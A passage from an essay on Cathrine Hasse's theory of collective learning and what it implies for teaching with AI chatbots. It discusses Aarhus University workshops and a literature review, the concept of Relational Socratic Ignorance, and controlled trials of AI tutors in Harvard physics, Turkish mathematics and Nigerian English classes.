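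Her explanation is that people "stretch" to engage with machines. Neff and Nagy describe an early case, the 1960s chatbot Eliza, which picked out keywords and turned users' statements into questions. People told it their secrets and took it seriously even after its maker, Joseph Weizenbaum, explained how it worked. Hasse fears that this habit could change how people learn. If they accept a machine's answer as they would a person's, they may get used to collecting answers and stop asking for reasons.

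Most people in her studies eventually stopped stretching, however. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh suggested that people who talk to a robot move from calling it "it" to calling it "he" or "she". Hasse observed the reverse in Danish care. People first met the robot with expectations from films and stories, but in time they came to see it as a machine. The woman with Paro was an exception, perhaps partly because of her dementia, since a person has to remember earlier conversations to grow tired of them.

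Hasse wrote in 2022 that people lost interest in social robots because the robots could not communicate like humans, and that only robots with a hidden human operator kept people talking for long. Language models can now keep up a conversation without an operator. By her account, people therefore have less reason to lose interest, and they may keep adapting to the machine for much longer than the residents and staff she studied.

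## Teaching with AI, and how the book was received

If people learn as members of groups, a student working alone with an AI tutor misses part of what a course provides. Hasse's 2020 book has a chapter titled "Posthumanist learning in education", but the book came out almost three years before ChatGPT. Her proposals for teaching with chatbots therefore come from later research at Aarhus University, most of it with the anthropologists Maja Hojer Bruun and Jakob Krause-Jensen.

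### What a personal tutor leaves out

Developers of AI tutors often promise to adapt lessons to each student. Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse (2025), in *Skrivning, læsning, tekst og refleksiv tænkning med generativ AI* ("Writing, reading, text and reflective thinking with generative AI"), object that this promise is based on a view of learning as information processing in an individual mind. They argue that it leaves out the other students, although Danish universities rely heavily on classes and study groups, and that it reduces the teacher to a helper or removes the teacher entirely. They prefer the philosopher Gert Biesta's view that a teacher "has to bring something to the educational situation that was not there already".

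It is harder to notice when the discipline is missing. A word such as "learning" has one meaning in everyday speech, others in politics and several more in competing research traditions. A chatbot that explains it in general terms doesn't tell a student which meaning her course uses.

Students who read a textbook at home also do without the group and the teacher, and nobody concludes that they should stop reading. But a textbook has an author whose position they can look up and dispute, and a teacher usually chose it. Bruun and colleagues complain that ChatGPT gave their students confidently worded bullet points without sources, which hid the fact that all knowledge comes from somewhere. They add that newer chatbots do cite sources, though often very generally, so this complaint will probably matter less over time. Their objection to replacing teachers is more durable, but it doesn't count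 against a chatbot that students use for a course and then discuss in class.

### What researchers had studied by 2024

The same three anthropologists had already reviewed the research on chatbots in the humanities and social sciences. According to Aarhus University, they screened nearly 14,000 articles from 2018 to spring 2024. Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse (2024), in *Store sprogmodeller og AI-chatbots på videregående uddannelser* ("Large language models and AI chatbots in higher education"), included 141 studies. They found that researchers seldom explained what they meant by learning, and that very few had studied how people used chatbots in actual teaching. Most studies were about individual students planning, monitoring and evaluating their own learning.

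One of their examples is a creative thinking course with 123 students at a university in Taiwan. A chatbot there matched human teachers at delivering course material, although the students' results did not improve. It also sent students messages, such as one giving a 72% probability of passing, calculated from their online behaviour. These messages were personal in that each student got a different number, but a teacher who knew the student might have asked what was going wrong.

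In another example, 24 teachers at Stockholm University graded six take-home assignments without knowing whether students or ChatGPT had written them. Several said they graded more strictly simply because a student could have used ChatGPT. ChatGPT had changed how teachers treated students, including any who had never used it, and a comparison of students with and without a tutor would miss this effect.

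The reviewers have a stake in their conclusion, since the research they find missing is the kind they do themselves. They are also inconsistent about evidence. They ask whether drug companies could release a product without research into its effects, but regulators approve drugs largely on the basis of randomized trials, which the reviewers distrust in education. They give good reasons for caution: developers often test their own systems, journals prefer positive results, and a test score is a poor measure of learning if the student did the work with AI. However, these are reasons to run independent trials with exams that students sit without AI, not to abandon trials.

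### "What is education?"

For their own study, Hasse, Bruun and Kasper Ørsted Knaap held two all-day workshops in May and June 2023 with students from their master's programme in educational anthropology. Eleven people took part. Going by the figures for each workshop, ten were students, two of whom also helped run the workshops, and one was a teacher.

Everyone first had five minutes to answer the question "What is education?" in about five lines, without any aids. One group then spent half an hour revising their answers with ChatGPT, while the other worked with a three-page text from the field. The groups then swapped aids, and everyone wrote a final answer of about half a page. The researchers collected all the answers and up to 100 pages of prompts, and interviewed the participants the same day.

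In their first answers, seven of the eleven wrote in some way about *dannelse*, in the sense of broader personal, social and cultural development. ChatGPT's first answers never mentioned it and described education as a process through which people acquire knowledge and skills and prepare for society and the labour market.

Some participants argued with ChatGPT. One, whom Hasse and colleagues call Thulla, told it in her third prompt that she did not want to focus on academic learning and growth, and in her fifth that she was not interested in adapting to a changing labour market. Others adopted ChatGPT's framing. Lydia took over its distinction between formal and informal teaching and its diplomatic habit of writing that education "can have many different purposes". She said afterwards that ChatGPT had sent her off on tangents.

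Preceding learning seems to explain much of the difference. Five of the participants who began with *dannelse* had trained as teachers, and *dannelse* is part of the official purpose of Danish primary and lower secondary schools. Because they knew the concept, they could notice that *dannelse* was missing and ask for it, which a student without the concept could hardly do.

ChatGPT may have left out *dannelse* because the question asked about *uddannelse*, the ordinary Danish word for schooling and qualifications, which a dictionary might also define without mentioning *dannelse*. Hasse may still be right that the model's American origins explain the omission, but her group did not compare ChatGPT's answers with those of a Danish reference work or a model trained on more Danish text.

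It is also unclear how much the students who resisted learned. Kirsten, a trained teacher, found her first and last answers very similar. Alice said she had used ChatGPT only to check her own knowledge and had not needed it. Hasse and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts to make ChatGPT discuss *dannelse* may have kept students from asking deeper questions. Lydia was too easily led, but Kirsten's preceding learning may have kept her from accepting new ideas as well as bad ones.

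### Relational Socratic Ignorance

The researchers used this case to develop a teaching concept called Relational Socratic Ignorance. It starts from Socrates, who said at his trial that he was wiser than other men in one small respect, because he did not think he knew what he did not know. Hasse and colleagues add that what a person does not know is always relative to some framework that makes it worth knowing. Even Socrates' ignorance had such a framework, since it concerned what made an Athenian nobleman virtuous. A student's framework is the academic one of her course, so her questions to an AI should come from it.

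If a student of educational anthropology asks ChatGPT what education is, she gets an answer that would suit almost anyone. If she knows what her discipline studies, she might ask instead how people in a particular place decide who counts as educated, and what a child there has to learn outside school. She still doesn't know the answer, but her ignorance is now useful for anthropology, and a student of economics or law would need to be ignorant of something different.

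This differs from the Socratic method, in which a teacher leads someone along by asking questions, and from advice on wording prompts, such as giving the chatbot a role or a few examples to follow. A student can use all the recommended techniques and still ask a question that is no use to her course.

Hasse had used part of the idea before she applied it to students. *Socratic ignorance in processes of learning with technology* (Hasse, 2023) is about workplace robots, which engineers often create far from the places where people use them. Staff then have to find out what they do not know about the robots. Students using a chatbot may not notice that they have anything to find out, because it answers any question at once.

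An obvious difficulty with the concept is that a new student needs the framework to ask good questions, but she enrolled to learn that framework. Plato raised a similar puzzle in the *Meno* about how a person can search for a thing without knowing what it is. Hasse and colleagues answer that teachers have to explain what is worth not knowing in their subject. Their experiment gives this some support, because the group that began with the three-page text later used it to write prompts.

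But if three pages help a student ask better questions, they might also help the chatbot give better answers. The researchers did not try giving ChatGPT the text. A teacher can now give a model the readings for a whole course, which would supply at least some of the missing framework. Students would still have to judge the answers, and Bruun and colleagues point out that first-year students can hardly do this yet. They conclude that chatbots increase these students' need for teaching.

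Another problem is that the participants who challenged ChatGPT were studying anthropology but mostly used a concept from teacher training to do so. ChatGPT's answers were also far from the anthropological framework, but the clearest resistance came from people defending their earlier profession. The case is therefore good evidence that preceding learning shapes what students ask, but weaker evidence that knowing a discipline's framework improves their questions.

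The concept is also some way from being a teaching method. Aarhus University's *Socratic Ignorance in Working with Generative AI Chatbots* describes a way to assess students by the quality of their prompts, their criticism of ChatGPT's output, an essay about their own ignorance and a follow-up interview. This assessment would reward Thulla for arguing and might help Lydia see what she had borrowed. In her interview with the university, Hasse said the group planned to test the concept in other subjects and design courses around it.

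### A year of reading with chatbots

Each workshop lasted a day and gave everyone the same task, so the workshops could not show what students do when they study by themselves. Bruun and Krause-Jensen observed students on the same programme throughout the 2023/2024 academic year, while also teaching them. They invited the whole year group of about 60 to two focus groups, one in September and one in June, and six students came to each. Nine students also sent extracts from their prompts and screenshots.

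The students used chatbots mostly for reading. Many of the set texts were in academic English, and a popular program called ChatPDF summarized them in Danish and suggested three questions about each. Some students said the summaries motivated them to read the full text. Others used the summaries when they were short of time and filed them with their own notes. Bruun and colleagues think the summaries are much less useful as notes than they seem, because people take notes to understand a text, not only to have a record of it.

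The students saw a difference between ChatPDF's questions and those their teachers sent out before class. One student, Susanne, said that ChatPDF's questions were about facts she could look up in the text, whereas the teachers asked her to notice how an author used a concept. Henriette added that the teachers connected the text to other texts and to a field of research. A doctoral student who taught on the programme had tried to write such questions with ChatGPT and found it bad at this, because it had no information about what she wanted the class to get out of the reading. It might have done better if she had told it, but she might first have had to work that out herself, which the researchers see as part of a teacher's job.

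Chatbots also made up for weak teaching. One student used ChatGPT to find the correct term for Judith Butler's theory of performativity, and then authors who had written about it. Her teacher asked if she couldn't have done the same through the library. The student agreed, but said she didn't know how, even though all the students had taken a short course in searching the library's databases.

Another student gave ChatGPT the official learning objectives for a module to make sure that her assignment met them. Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse admit that universities have spelled out the objectives so clearly that a text can meet them without any understanding behind it. They therefore recommend combining written work with an oral exam, as Danish humanities programmes often did before budget cuts. As a further reason, their review cites an experiment in which university staff caught only 54.5%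 of the assignments that students had written with AI, even with detection software.

Both Aarhus studies are small and come from one programme, where the researchers were also the teachers. The researchers promised to use pseudonyms and said they were not looking for cheats, but students might still have hesitated to tell their teachers how little they had read. The researchers also judged that the students who came to the focus groups were among the more engaged. The workshops used ChatGPT 3.5, and ChatPDF ran on a model of the same generation. Hasse and colleagues write that ChatGPT could not create a relevant academic framework by itself "anno 2025", a claim that goes beyond what they had tested two years earlier.

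### What controlled trials found

The Aarhus studies did not try to measure whether a tutor improves performance, but controlled trials can. Gregory Kestin and colleagues ran one with 194 students in a Harvard physics course, described in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). In the first week, half the students worked on problems in small groups in class, with help from instructors. The others covered the same material at home with a tutor built on GPT-4. The next week they swapped. Judging by median scores on tests before and after the lessons, students gained more than twice as much with the AI tutor. They typically finished in 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in class.

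This is awkward for Hasse because the students who had a group learned less. But the AI condition still relied on the teachers and the discipline. The course's instructors had written the tutor's instructions, given it worked solutions and set it to go one step at a time. Each student also had only one lesson with it, in a course that otherwise went on as usual. The trial is strong evidence that a well-prepared AI tutor can teach a single lesson better than a good class can, but it provides little evidence about how students would learn over a whole degree without classmates.

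Hasse would also ask what the tests left out. They measured what students knew about surface tension and fluid flow around the time of the lesson. In her fieldwork among physics students, she studied what they have to learn beyond the syllabus, including what local physicists consider important. Danish programmes, for instance, give Niels Bohr much more emphasis than Italian ones do. A test on fluid flow cannot show whether someone is learning to see which problems matter, or to defend an idea among physicists. Still, the trial gives no reason to think the tutor harmed this kind of learning, and students who learn the basics faster might have more time for it.

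Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while students who had received hints did about as well as that group.

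The result fits Hasse's fear that people will get used to collecting answers. It also supports her view that teachers should shape how students use a chatbot, since the teachers' hints largely prevented the harm. But explaining it does not require a theory of collective learning, because someone who copies solutions gets less practice whether or not she belongs to a group.

A trial in Nigeria came closer to what the Aarhus researchers recommend. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (Martín De Simone and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week after-school programme in which secondary students used Microsoft Copilot to learn English under their teachers' guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of students outside the programme. The other students had no extra lessons, so the teachers and the additional hours may explain part of the gain.

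None of these trials isolates the effect of discussion with other people, which Hasse thinks matters most. A trial that did would give the same tutor to students working alone and to students who also discuss its answers with classmates and a teacher. Months later, researchers could give both groups an unfamiliar problem and assess the questions they ask as well as their answers. If Hasse's theory is right, the second group would ask better questions.

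### Reviews and later use

Few reviews of the book exist. *Postdigital Science and Education* published one by J. Wallace in 2022. This is probably Jamie Wallace, an associate professor of educational anthropology at Aarhus who studies robots in workplaces. Aarhus University's *Podcasts* lists an episode with him alongside one in which Hasse introduces a chapter of the book. If he wrote the review, it did not come from an outsider.

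The book also received some attention in the United States. Clifford Anderson, a librarian at Vanderbilt University, interviewed Hasse for a podcast on teaching with technology. The catalogue entry for the recording, *Episode 095* (Anderson and Bruff, 2021), describes the book as "fascinating" and lists topics including Vygotsky, cyborgs and why it is harder to teach humans than gorillas. It is a friendly introduction to Hasse and does not assess the book critically.

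Hasse's own group has made the clearest use of the book so far. Both of the 2025 articles on chatbots cite it for the idea that students draw on what they have already learned. Outside the group, at least one philosophical response accepts her call for Socratic ignorance about new technologies but argues that people also need a more nuanced understanding of technology itself. This addition seems sensible, because a student may know exactly what she has yet to learn about anthropology and still misjudge what a chatbot can tell her.
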